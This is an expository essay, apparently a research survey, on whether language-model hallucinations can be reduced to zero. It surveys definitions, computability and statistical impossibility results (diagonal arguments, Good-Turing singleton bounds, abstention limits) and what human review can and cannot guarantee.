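# Whether language-model hallucinations can be reduced to zero, and what human review can guarantee

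## What counts as a hallucination, as zero, and as human review

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Its output is almost always fluent and often accurate, but it sometimes contains a falsehood that reads just like the true statements around it. Researchers call this a hallucination, a term that in its broad sense covers any plausible but false or unsupported statement a model produces. People who use these models for medical notes, court filings or financial reports want to know whether anyone can reduce such errors to zero and, if not, what human review can guarantee.

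In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", described as trading on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. Real expansions include the Production Guild of Great Britain and the PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics program that its developers presented in *Building pangenome graphs* (2023). None of the replies was "I don't know" or a question about where the abbreviation had appeared.

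A careful reader can reject Claude's answer without looking anything up, because its initials do not spell PGGB and a privately held fund does not trade on a public exchange. The other two answers have the right initials and sound plausible, so the reader has to look them up.

### How a model comes to write such things

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they train it on enormous quantities of text to predict each word from the words before it. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) describe the resulting base model as an initial chatbot that generates text by repeatedly applying the next-word predictor.

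The quantity that pre-training drives down is short enough to write out. For a text of *n* words *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the loss is

−[log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)],

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next. High probabilities for the actual words mean a low loss. The formula has no term for whether the text is true. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with invented people: "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is true in their toy example and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is false, yet the sentences have the same shape and nothing in the wording separates them. Nor does the training text come with true-or-false labels, a point that the company makes in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The model gets only positive examples of fluent language. Pre-training therefore rewards plausibility,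 which goes together with truth often enough to make base models impressive, and comes apart from it often enough to cause trouble.

Post-training then trains the base model to follow instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the main techniques: further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may come from human ratings or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the result. Developers can therefore use explicit judgements about correctness at this stage, and ideally the model also learns abstention, which means declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Finally, developers build the model into a product with other components. The most important one for factual work is retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to answer from.

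### Three senses of one word

The simplest definition, used by Horokh and Rizzo, is that a hallucination is any false information a language model outputs. If a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, it has hallucinated, because Jon Fosse won. The documents the model was given and how sure it sounded don't matter under this definition.

Researchers working on translation and summarisation, where the model always has a source text, came to use "hallucination" in a different sense, to mean a statement that the source does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article reporting that a company's quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary gives the correct revenue but says the company exceeded expectations. The older literature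 calls this an "intrinsic" hallucination because it contradicts the source. An "extrinsic" hallucination adds something that the source neither confirms nor denies, and it may be true. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a study of 213 prescriptions, adjudicators found 42 hallucinations in the unaided model's reviews, including 16 fabricated drug interactions that were not in the package insert.

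The narrowest of the three senses counts only confident errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines a hallucination as incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification, and treats a properly hedged error as a hypothesis that the reader may take or leave. The argument for drawing the line there depends on whether models can tell their good answers from their bad ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of a confident error in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work on PGGB. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as day and month, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which are wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

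The same answer can count as a hallucination under one of these definitions but not under another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher could call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge would mark it correct. The table lists this case with four others, the last two of which are hypothetical.

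| Answer | False? | Unsupported by the supplied source? | Confident error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes has no real address, after a passage that houses him in Baker Street | No | Yes | No |
| Revenue beat expectations, after an article reporting a miss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "03-07" for Kalai's birthday | Yes | No source supplied | Yes |
| "Possibly 3 July, but I am not sure" | Yes, if graded as an answer | No source supplied | No |
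| A summary that copies a wrong dose from a patient's file | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row matters in practice because a system can be perfectly faithful to its documents and still repeat their mistakes. A guarantee of faithfulness therefore ensures accuracy only if the documents are accurate.

Liu and colleagues try to bring the definitions under one formula. Whoever runs a test must first fix a reference world *W* (a source document, a database, the facts at large) and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. The tester then splits the answer *y* to an input *x* into separate claims, each true, false or unknown relative to *W* and *P*. The answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This definition makes testers state their choice of reference world, though it does not determine which one they should use. Under it, a long answer with one false claim among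 twenty counts as a single hallucinated answer, although 95% of its claims are not false. Rates per answer and rates per claim are therefore different measures, and authors do not always say which they are reporting.

Researchers do not define hallucination consistently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought the field should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four said their own work had done so.

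Vendors have had more to gain from the vagueness. *Legal RAG Hallucinations* quotes LexisNexis advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool. Read narrowly, this means that each link leads to a real document, but a busy lawyer could easily take it as a promise that the answer is right. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, by the same researchers, objects that providers making such claims had neither produced hard evidence nor defined the term precisely. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* reports that most companies in the field have since moved away from the claim.

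### Three meanings of zero

"Zero hallucinations" is also ambiguous, even when people agree on what counts as a hallucination. It might mean that the model makes no error on any possible input. This standard is very strict because it covers every finite string of characters, most of which nobody will ever type. A model fails it by making an error on a single input, however contrived.

Zero hallucinations might instead mean no errors on the inputs that actually occur. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) emphasize this distinction in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, relying on the fact that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on forever, and a model answers only the first twenty correctly. It fails on infinitely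 many questions, but the chance that a user asks one of them is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

A negligible error rate is still not zero. If a million users each ask that model one question, the expected number of wrong answers is about one, and the chance of no wrong answers is only about 38%. The error rate is also specific to one mix of questions. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, ran the same clinical query 100 times through a system with retrieval, varying only how much conversation came before it. The system hallucinated 5% of the time with no earlier conversation and 40% of the time after ten earlier exchanges.

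The third meaning of zero, and the one a test can establish, is that somebody looked for errors and found none. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a study by Wada and colleagues in which retrieval eliminated all hallucinated responses across a set of questions about the contrast media that radiologists use. The strength of such a result depends on how many cases were tested. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a rule of thumb from medical statistics, the rule of three, for samples larger than 30. If *n* trials produce no events, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/*n*. This is because, with a true error rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ; setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A hundred flawless answers are therefore compatible with an error rate of 3%. To support a claim of fewer than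 one error in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 flawless answers.

Small subgroups and missed errors further weaken the evidence from an observed zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups in drug trials. If only 60 of 3,000 clean answers concerned children's doses, the limit on the error rate for those answers is 5%, not 0.1%. The rule also assumes that graders catch every error. If they catch only half, the limit on the true error rate after *n* clean answers doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

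Whichever definition of zero is used, a system can reach it trivially. Horokh and Rizzo note that a model which always outputs "I don't know" has a hallucination rate of exactly zero, though it is useless. Kalai and colleagues, in the 2025 version, describe a calculator joined to a fixed database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates either. Error-free systems are therefore easy to build, but people want to know how much a system can answer without making errors.

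An error rate means little without coverage, the share of questions that a system answers instead of abstaining. In 2025, OpenAI published figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini abstained on 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The newer model made about a third as many errors, partly because it answered only 48% of the questions, against 99% for o4-mini. Among the questions it did answer, it was wrong 54% of the time, against 76% for o4-mini, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than the raw error rates suggest. Yona and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy over both all questions and attempted questions, which keeps readers from misjudging an improvement in this way.

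### Three things a reviewer may supply

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, existing techniques reduce failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Human review, in which a person checks a model's output before anyone uses it, is supposed to make up the difference, and professional rules in medicine, law and finance often require it. But "human in the loop" covers several jobs, and a person can do one without doing the others.

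One job of human review is to notice errors, which is measured by the detection rate, the share of a model's errors that the reviewer spots. In the prescription study, giving the model information from package inserts reduced the number of prescriptions with a hallucination from 42 to 10 out of 213, or 4.7%. Suppose a pharmacist then checks all 213, catches eight of the ten errors, corrects them properly and introduces no new ones. The residual error rate, the share of outputs still wrong after review, is 2 in 213, or just under 1%. Under these assumptions, it equals the model's error rate multiplied by one minus the detection rate, so review gets to zero only if the reviewer misses nothing. The errors that reach the pharmacist may also be difficult ones. Eight of the ten in the study concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined several drugs.

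Deciding what to do about an error is separate from noticing it. The pharmacist may spot a doubtful warning and still have to choose whether to ignore it, telephone the doctor or withhold the drug. Good judgement can protect a patient from an error that nobody identified, for instance when a doctor rejects a recommendation because it does not fit the patient. Judgement can also fail after a reviewer has noticed the problem, if the reviewer defers to the software anyway. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

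The third job is to take responsibility, which means answering to a patient, client, court or regulator when something goes wrong. A person can take full responsibility by signing a document without reading it. Being responsible may make reviewers more careful, and it identifies whom an injured party can pursue, but it does not itself remove false statements from the document. An institution that calls its human reviewer a safeguard might mean any of the three jobs, and evidence that the reviewer does one well is not evidence about the other two. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers' responsibilities in supervising and verifying AI output as a central open question for the profession. The question is hard partly because a partner can supervise a filing, by approving it and answering for it, without verifying any of its citations.

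## The argument from computability that some errors are unavoidable

Under the strictest standard of zero hallucinations, a model must make no error on any possible input. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no model can meet this standard. They use computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a computer program can solve given unlimited time and memory.

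Truth in the real world is hard to define formally, so the argument uses a simpler, formal world. In it, an input is any finite string of characters, and a ground-truth function *f* assigns to each input *s* a single correct output *f*(*s*). A language model *h* is any program that takes a string and always finishes with an answer. Its developers train it on correct examples, pairs (*s*, *f*(*s*)), and may use as many as they like. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one input *s* on which its output differs from *f*(*s*). Any mismatch counts, whether or not the wrong output is plausible, so a model avoids hallucinating only if at some stage it gives the correct output for every input.

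Unlike real models, these imaginary ones have training data with no mistakes and computers that never run out of memory. If even they must fail, we should expect real models to fail too.

Xu and colleagues prove three main theorems. First, for any list of models that a program could write out one after another, there is a computable ground truth on which every model in the list makes an error at every stage of training. Second, there is a computable ground truth on which every model in the list makes infinitely many errors. Third, for any single model, whether or not it is on such a list, there is a computable ground truth on which it errs at every stage of training and makes infinitely many errors. The first two theorems already cover existing models, because these all run in polynomial time (their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) and a program can list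 all polynomial-time programs.

### The diagonal argument on a small table

The proof adapts a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It uses a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, filled in with the models' answers. In this made-up corner of such a table, all the answers are whole numbers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
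|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Truth that catches each model once | 8 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Truth that catches each model forever | 8 | 6 | 10 | 7 |

We can make every model wrong at least once by adding one to each number on the diagonal (7, 4, 9, 3) and using the results as the correct answers. The correct answer to question 1 is then 8, so Model 1 gets it wrong. The correct answer to question 2 is 5, so Model 2 gets that wrong. In general, the *n*th model is wrong on the *n*th question. A model may still be right on other questions, as Model 1 is on questions 2 and 4.

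We can make every model err infinitely often by defining the correct answer to question *n* as one more than the largest answer that any of the first *n* models gives to it. For question 4, the first four models answer 4, 1, 6 and 3, so the correct answer is 7. Model 1 is therefore wrong on every question, and Model 2 is wrong on every question from question 2 onwards. In general, Model *n* is wrong on question *n* and on all of the infinitely many questions after it.

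More training does not eliminate these errors, because the full table has a separate row for each model at each stage of its training. Asking the model to check its own work does not eliminate them either, because a model that reasons step by step and then reviews its answer is still a program with its own row. Xu and colleagues therefore conclude that such methods can reduce hallucination but never eliminate it.

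The argument is valid but easy to misread. For each model or list of models, the theorems construct facts that contradict its answers, but they do not describe a body of facts that no model could learn. Anyone can compute the truth row by running the models and adding one, so a program outside the list gives all the right answers. Xu and colleagues also prove that for any list of ground truths that a program can write out, some model can learn each one perfectly from a finite number of examples.

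Bowen Xu (2025) caricatures the construction as a dialogue in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. A tester asks for 1 + 1, the model answers 2, and the tester declares that the answer is 3. After retraining, the model answers 3, and the tester declares that it is 4. The model is always wrong in this world, but few people would call its first answer a hallucination.

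Xu and colleagues extend their result to the real world by observing that their formal world is part of it. That step works only if models fail on some real question whose correct answer is fixed, rather than changed to make each model wrong. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Suppose a model got this wrong for only finitely many programs. An engineer could store the right answers for those programs in a table, and the table and the model together would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do. So the model must fail on infinitely many programs. Shi and colleagues' version of the argument also covers models that choose their outputs at random, as chatbots usually do.

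### How much an infinite set of inputs can matter

Suzuki and colleagues accept the impossibility result and strengthen it by giving a single ground truth, though no longer a computable one, on which every model errs on infinitely many inputs. But they argue that the total probability of those inputs may be tiny. Long inputs are the natural example, because there are infinitely many of them and people rarely type them.

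As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the questions people ask a system have at most 100 words, 9% have 101 to 200, and each further range of 100 words is ten times rarer than the one before. A model that answers every question of up to 500 words correctly and every longer one wrongly would then err on one question in 100,000.

Suzuki and colleagues formalize this observation by proving that a training procedure exists which, whatever the ground truth, brings the chance of a hallucination below any chosen level, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The procedure needs enough training questions, each paired with an acceptable answer and drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. To know beforehand how many are enough, a developer also needs to know, for each length, a guaranteed minimum share of inputs that are shorter.

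The procedure in the proof is rote memorisation. The program stores every question it has seen with its answer and returns an empty string for everything else. "Enough" data therefore means enough to include nearly every string that users are likely to type. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the structure of language, every training procedure needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with input length in the worst case.

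They use the memoriser, which they don't recommend as a design, to argue that when a deployed model errs too often, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the limit that the diagonal argument proves. That seems right. But nobody could collect the data that the theorem requires, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a real system.

### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu has a more direct objection to the infinite sets. Real inputs have limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and in theory a training set could contain them all. This rules out infinitely many errors, but a finite number can still be as large as 4 × 10²⁸.

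Xu also objects to defining hallucination as any mismatch with the correct output. If each input has only one correct output, a harmless rewording counts as an error, and so does "I don't know". Suzuki and colleagues avoid this by allowing a set of acceptable outputs for each input. Xu does not count some real errors as hallucinations, such as when a model names Chang'an, a former capital, as the capital of China because its knowledge is outdated.

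Xu nevertheless agrees that hallucination is inevitable, for a different reason. Some hallucinations come from false memorisation, where a model contradicts its training data, and developers can in principle correct these. The rest come from false generalisation. Training data usually supports several ways of extending a pattern to new cases, and a model may pick a wrong one. In what Xu calls a closed world, future questions resemble past ones, and more data makes such errors rare. In an open world, where places, times and tasks have no fixed bounds, future questions are not guaranteed to resemble past ones. Bertrand Russell's example is a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day and expects food as usual on the day it is slaughtered. A second model trained to catch the first one's errors would also have to generalise to new cases, and could fail in the same way.

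This argument challenges the weakest assumption in Suzuki and colleagues' theorem, that training questions and users' questions come from the same distribution. It also resembles the way real systems fail far more closely than the diagonal argument does. But it doesn't prove that errors are inevitable. An answer that experience cannot guarantee may still be right, and a lucky model might keep guessing correctly for as long as anyone used it. Xu also concedes that developers can often make hallucinations rare or negligible in restricted domains.

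The argument also assumes that the model answers rather than abstains. Xu rejects a model that abstains on everything it has not memorised, because a system given 1 + 1 = 2 and *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2. But a system could generalise where it has good grounds and abstain elsewhere. The question is then how much it could answer without ever being wrong.

### What abstention costs

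In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024), Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues prove that, for certain collections of basic arithmetic problems, any program that always answers and accepts every equivalent wording will err infinitely often. They also describe a program that never errs on the same problems. Within a time limit set by the user, it returns either a correct answer with a valid explanation or "I don't know". This program is an ideal one, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that practical methods, such as refusing below a confidence threshold, achieve the same thing.

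*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines what a system loses in general by abstaining. The system receives questions of the form "Does *x* belong to this set?" and always replies, in finite time, with Yes, No or Abstain. It is sound if every Yes and every No it gives is correct, and it covers a group of questions if it answers Yes or No to all of them. A model that always replies "I don't know" is sound but covers nothing.

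If two sets, *A* and *B*, have no members in common, and the system answers Yes for everything in *A* and No for everything in *B*, then the collection of items that receive a Yes contains all of *A* and nothing from *B*. This collection separates the two sets, however the system treats items that belong to neither. If the system is a computer program, running it shows whether an item is in the collection, so the separator is computable. But some pairs of sets, called computably inseparable, have no computable separator. No computable system can be both free of error and complete over such a pair.

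The "consistent guessing problem", which *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, provides a concrete pair. Let *A* contain the programs that eventually return TRUE and *B* those that eventually return FALSE; other programs run forever. No sound system can answer "Will this program return TRUE?" for every member of both sets. For any such system, there is a program *P* that submits its own code to the system, returns FALSE if the system replies Yes, and returns TRUE if the system replies No or abstains. Any definite answer about *P* is therefore wrong. The system can stay sound by abstaining, but it then fails to answer a question that anyone could settle by running *P*.

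Imamura also gives an example from mathematics. In a consistent formal theory of ordinary arithmetic, the provable and refutable statements are computably inseparable, meaning that no program can say Yes to every provable statement and No to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on statements that are neither.

The obstacle disappears for decidable theories, in which an algorithm can settle every statement. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no general multiplication, is a standard example. In principle, a system could answer every question in it correctly and never abstain. But Xu and colleagues list it among the problems on which models will hallucinate, because the time needed to decide a statement of length *n* grows at least as fast as 2 to the power 2^(*cn*), for some positive constant *c*. Imamura also remarks that even when an algorithm exists, a deployed language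 model may not follow it.

### A deployed system and ordinary questions

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites the diagonal argument and other results as proof that hallucination is inevitable in any learning system that operates over open-ended domains. If this means that no computable system can answer every possible question correctly, it is true, and no vendor could keep a promise to deliver such a system.

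The argument shows very little about a deployed system that people use for ordinary questions. A simple lookup program can report whether a package insert lists an interaction between two drugs, or whether a court decided a particular case, because the records are finite. No theorem here implies that a language model must get such a question wrong, or gives a rate at which it will. Xu and colleagues also accept that their theorem about single models no longer applies once a model receives information from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine. This doesn't prove that such a model can avoid hallucinating. Shi and colleagues do prove that a model with retrieval can reach zero hallucinations, but they assume that retrieval is always right.

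Xu and colleagues' own experiment illustrates the gap between the theorem and the errors people see. They asked language models to list every string of a given length made from the letters *a* and *b*. The number of strings doubles with each added letter, so a model limited to polynomial time must eventually fail. The two GPT-4 models they tested succeeded up to length six and failed at length seven. But the full answer at length seven is only 128 strings, or 896 characters, which was well within what the models could process, so the doubling cannot explain why they failed there.

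Computability cannot explain why a chatbot makes up someone's birthday, because stating a birthday takes almost no computation. The more relevant argument is statistical and concerns facts that appear rarely in the training data.

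## The argument from statistics that rare facts produce errors

A model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523, even if nobody has ever written that down. But it cannot work out a person's birthday from their name, because no rule connects the two. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) call facts like the birthday arbitrary and prove that a base model which predicts text well must get such facts wrong at a certain minimum rate.

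A program that predicts text well can still be an unreliable source of facts. "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" illustrates this with the sentence "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people write many sentences like this one. But if the same program writes such sentences by itself, combining plausible names, foods and restaurants, nearly all of them will be false.

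### Why facts seen once matter

Suppose that 1,000 documents each state one arbitrary fact. In statistics, the missing mass is the probability that the next document from the same source will state a fact that is in none of them. I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once. If 200 of the 1,000 documents state a fact that no other document states, the estimate is 20%.

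If we take each of the 1,000 documents out of the pile in turn and look for its fact in the other 999, the search fails for exactly 200 documents. A document taken out at random is much like a new one, so the search should fail for about one in five new documents too.

The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to the probability that a model generates a statement, not to the confidence it expresses in an answer. In their sense, a model is calibrated if each group of statements that it is equally likely to produce is as common in its output as in real text.

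A calibrated model must then give the unseen statements, taken together, at least about 20% of its output, because that is their share of real text. It has no means of telling which of them are true. False ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false. The exact result is that, with probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

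where *n* is the number of training documents and the singleton rate is the fraction of them whose fact appears exactly once. The last two terms are usually tiny.

The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact and that the training text contains no errors. Both assumptions make the model's task easier, and because of the second, the proof shows that bad data is not the only cause of hallucination. The proof depends more on a third assumption, called regularity, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. Kalai and Vempala can relax this somewhat, but it fits poorly even when a person eats the same lunch every day, since a model could learn the habit and predict tomorrow's lunch.

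Many facts appear only once even in a training set as big as the web, because developers delete duplicate documents and because obituaries and minutes of public meetings contain many details that nobody repeats. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once also stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

### Writing a true statement and recognising one

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues reach a similar bound by a different method, comparing generating a valid statement with recognising one. This method also accounts for users' questions and for abstention.

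The "is-it-valid" task is to classify statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements come from the source of the training text, which is again free of errors. The other half come from the set *E* of all plausible errors, picked at random with equal probability. Any language model can be used for this task because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is classified as valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors, and as invalid otherwise.

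Theorem 1 relates the model's exam result to its writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration only at the threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the model can make an exam mistake only by accepting an error. Each error it accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the exam, but the model generates that error with probability greater than 1/|*E*|. So above the threshold, the model's rate of generating errors is at least twice its rate of exam mistakes.

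Below the threshold, the only mistakes are valid statements that the model rejects. Valid statements make up half of the exam, so doubling this part of the misclassification rate gives the share of real text that lies below the threshold. The share of the model's own output below the threshold differs from this by at most *δ*. Valid statements there account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total output, because there are only |*V*| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of the output below the threshold is errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

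The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as the example of a single birthday shows. A model that has no information about a person gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the exam wrong. No date is above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

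Pre-training tends to make *δ* small. If *δ* is not zero, the developers could lower the loss by multiplying every probability above the threshold by the same factor and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment will normally learn it. But a small *δ* does not show that a model knows the facts, since the ignorant model in the birthday example has a *δ* of zero.

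### The floor in numbers

Theorem 3 applies this to arbitrary facts. Training data has no bearing on the answer to a question that never came up in it, so we can imagine drawing the right answer by lot after training ends. On such questions, as Kalai and colleagues show in their proof, the exam candidate does no better than a coin toss. Twice one half is one, so the error rate is at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With probability of at least 99%,

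error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know".

Suppose that 20% of the training examples are singletons, each person has 364 wrong birthdays and *N* is 100 million. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. Subtracting both from 0.20 leaves a floor of about 0.18, before subtracting *δ*. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of data.

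| Training examples | Term for sample size | Floor before subtracting *δ* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.90 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100 million | 0.0146 | 0.180 |
| 10 billion | 0.0017 | 0.193 |

The floor rises with more data only because the table keeps the singleton rate at 20% and a larger sample makes the estimate more certain. If the extra data repeated facts that had appeared only once, the singleton rate would fall, and so would the floor.

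This lower bound on the error rate could not be raised by much, because Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate, with 100 million examples, is at most about 0.201. The model memorises every answer in its training data. For any other question, it abstains as often as the source text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. All its errors therefore concern facts it has never seen, and the singletons, which are facts it has seen once, only indicate how many unseen facts there are. Real models may also get once-seen facts wrong, but the theorem does not require it.

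Country capitals are the opposite case, because most of them appear many times in any large training set. The singleton rate is therefore close to zero, and the theorem sets no floor. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it only gives a minimum error rate.

### The puzzle of invented references

Few references to books and articles should be singletons, meaning facts that appear only once in the training data. Like the name of a country's capital, a paper's title usually appears in several places, such as its author's web page, indexes and other papers' reference lists. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations.

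Kalai and colleagues attribute the problem to poor models. A neural network may fail to reproduce titles that a database filled from the same training text would reproduce reliably. Kalai and Vempala had already suggested limited capacity as a cause, since a model's parameters must also store many other kinds of information.

This kind of failure is provable for a simple enough model. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model uses only the words "out of", so it cannot match "her mind" to "She" and "his mind" to "He". If the two sentences are equally common and those are the only possible endings, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

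Calculating a similar figure for a modern network is much harder because it requires knowing the lowest misclassification rate that any setting of the network's parameters could achieve. The explanation for invented references is therefore plausible, but it doesn't predict how often they should occur. Still, if an answer appears many times in the training data, no statistical law prevents a model from getting it right, and looking it up in a database is a sensible remedy. The same should apply to court decisions that later judgments cite often.

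### Saying anything new

Calibration may force a model to hallucinate, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that bad calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. They replace calibration with a simpler property, innovation, which is the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data.

Every hallucination is an innovation, because the training data in this framework contains only truths. Innovations are also almost always hallucinations. Let *K* be the largest possible number of facts and |*U*| the number of statements missing from the training data. If a model innovates at all, it hallucinates with probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|. For any small chance of failure *δ* (a different quantity from the *δ* above), the share of innovations that are false is at least 1 − *K*/(*δ*|*U*|), with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For example, with at most 1,000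 facts and ten million unseen statements, there is at least a 99% chance that at least 99% of the model's innovations are false.

This bound does not include the number of training documents. One version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem has a correction term that grows with the training set, so with the numbers above it gives no floor for more than about 100 documents. Under that version, a large enough collection might still eliminate the errors. Kalai and Vempala ruled this out by adding an assumption about how probable unseen facts are, and Das and Srivastava rule it out without that assumption. More data can still help by leaving fewer facts unseen, but it doesn't eliminate the errors of a model that keeps producing new statements.

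This result depends heavily on its definition of truth. A statement counts as a fact only if the source of the training text could have produced it. A model trained on a sample of Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The proof also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a model cannot infer new facts from known ones, so it is unsurprising that its new statements are nearly always false.

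Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the regularity assumption makes scientific discovery practically impossible. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws on it will produce, on average, one hallucination for every discovery. If the chance is 90%, it will produce one hallucination for every nine discoveries. Errors remain, but their rate now depends on how well the model can judge whether unseen statements are true.

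### Avoiding errors by saying less

A model can also avoid errors by restricting itself to a narrow range of safe statements. In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan began another line of theory, which studies how much the model must give up to do this. In their setting, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, and the learner knows only that the true language is on some list of candidates. It sees valid strings one at a time and must produce new ones. They proved that, for any list of candidates, some algorithm makes finitely many errors and then produces only valid new strings.

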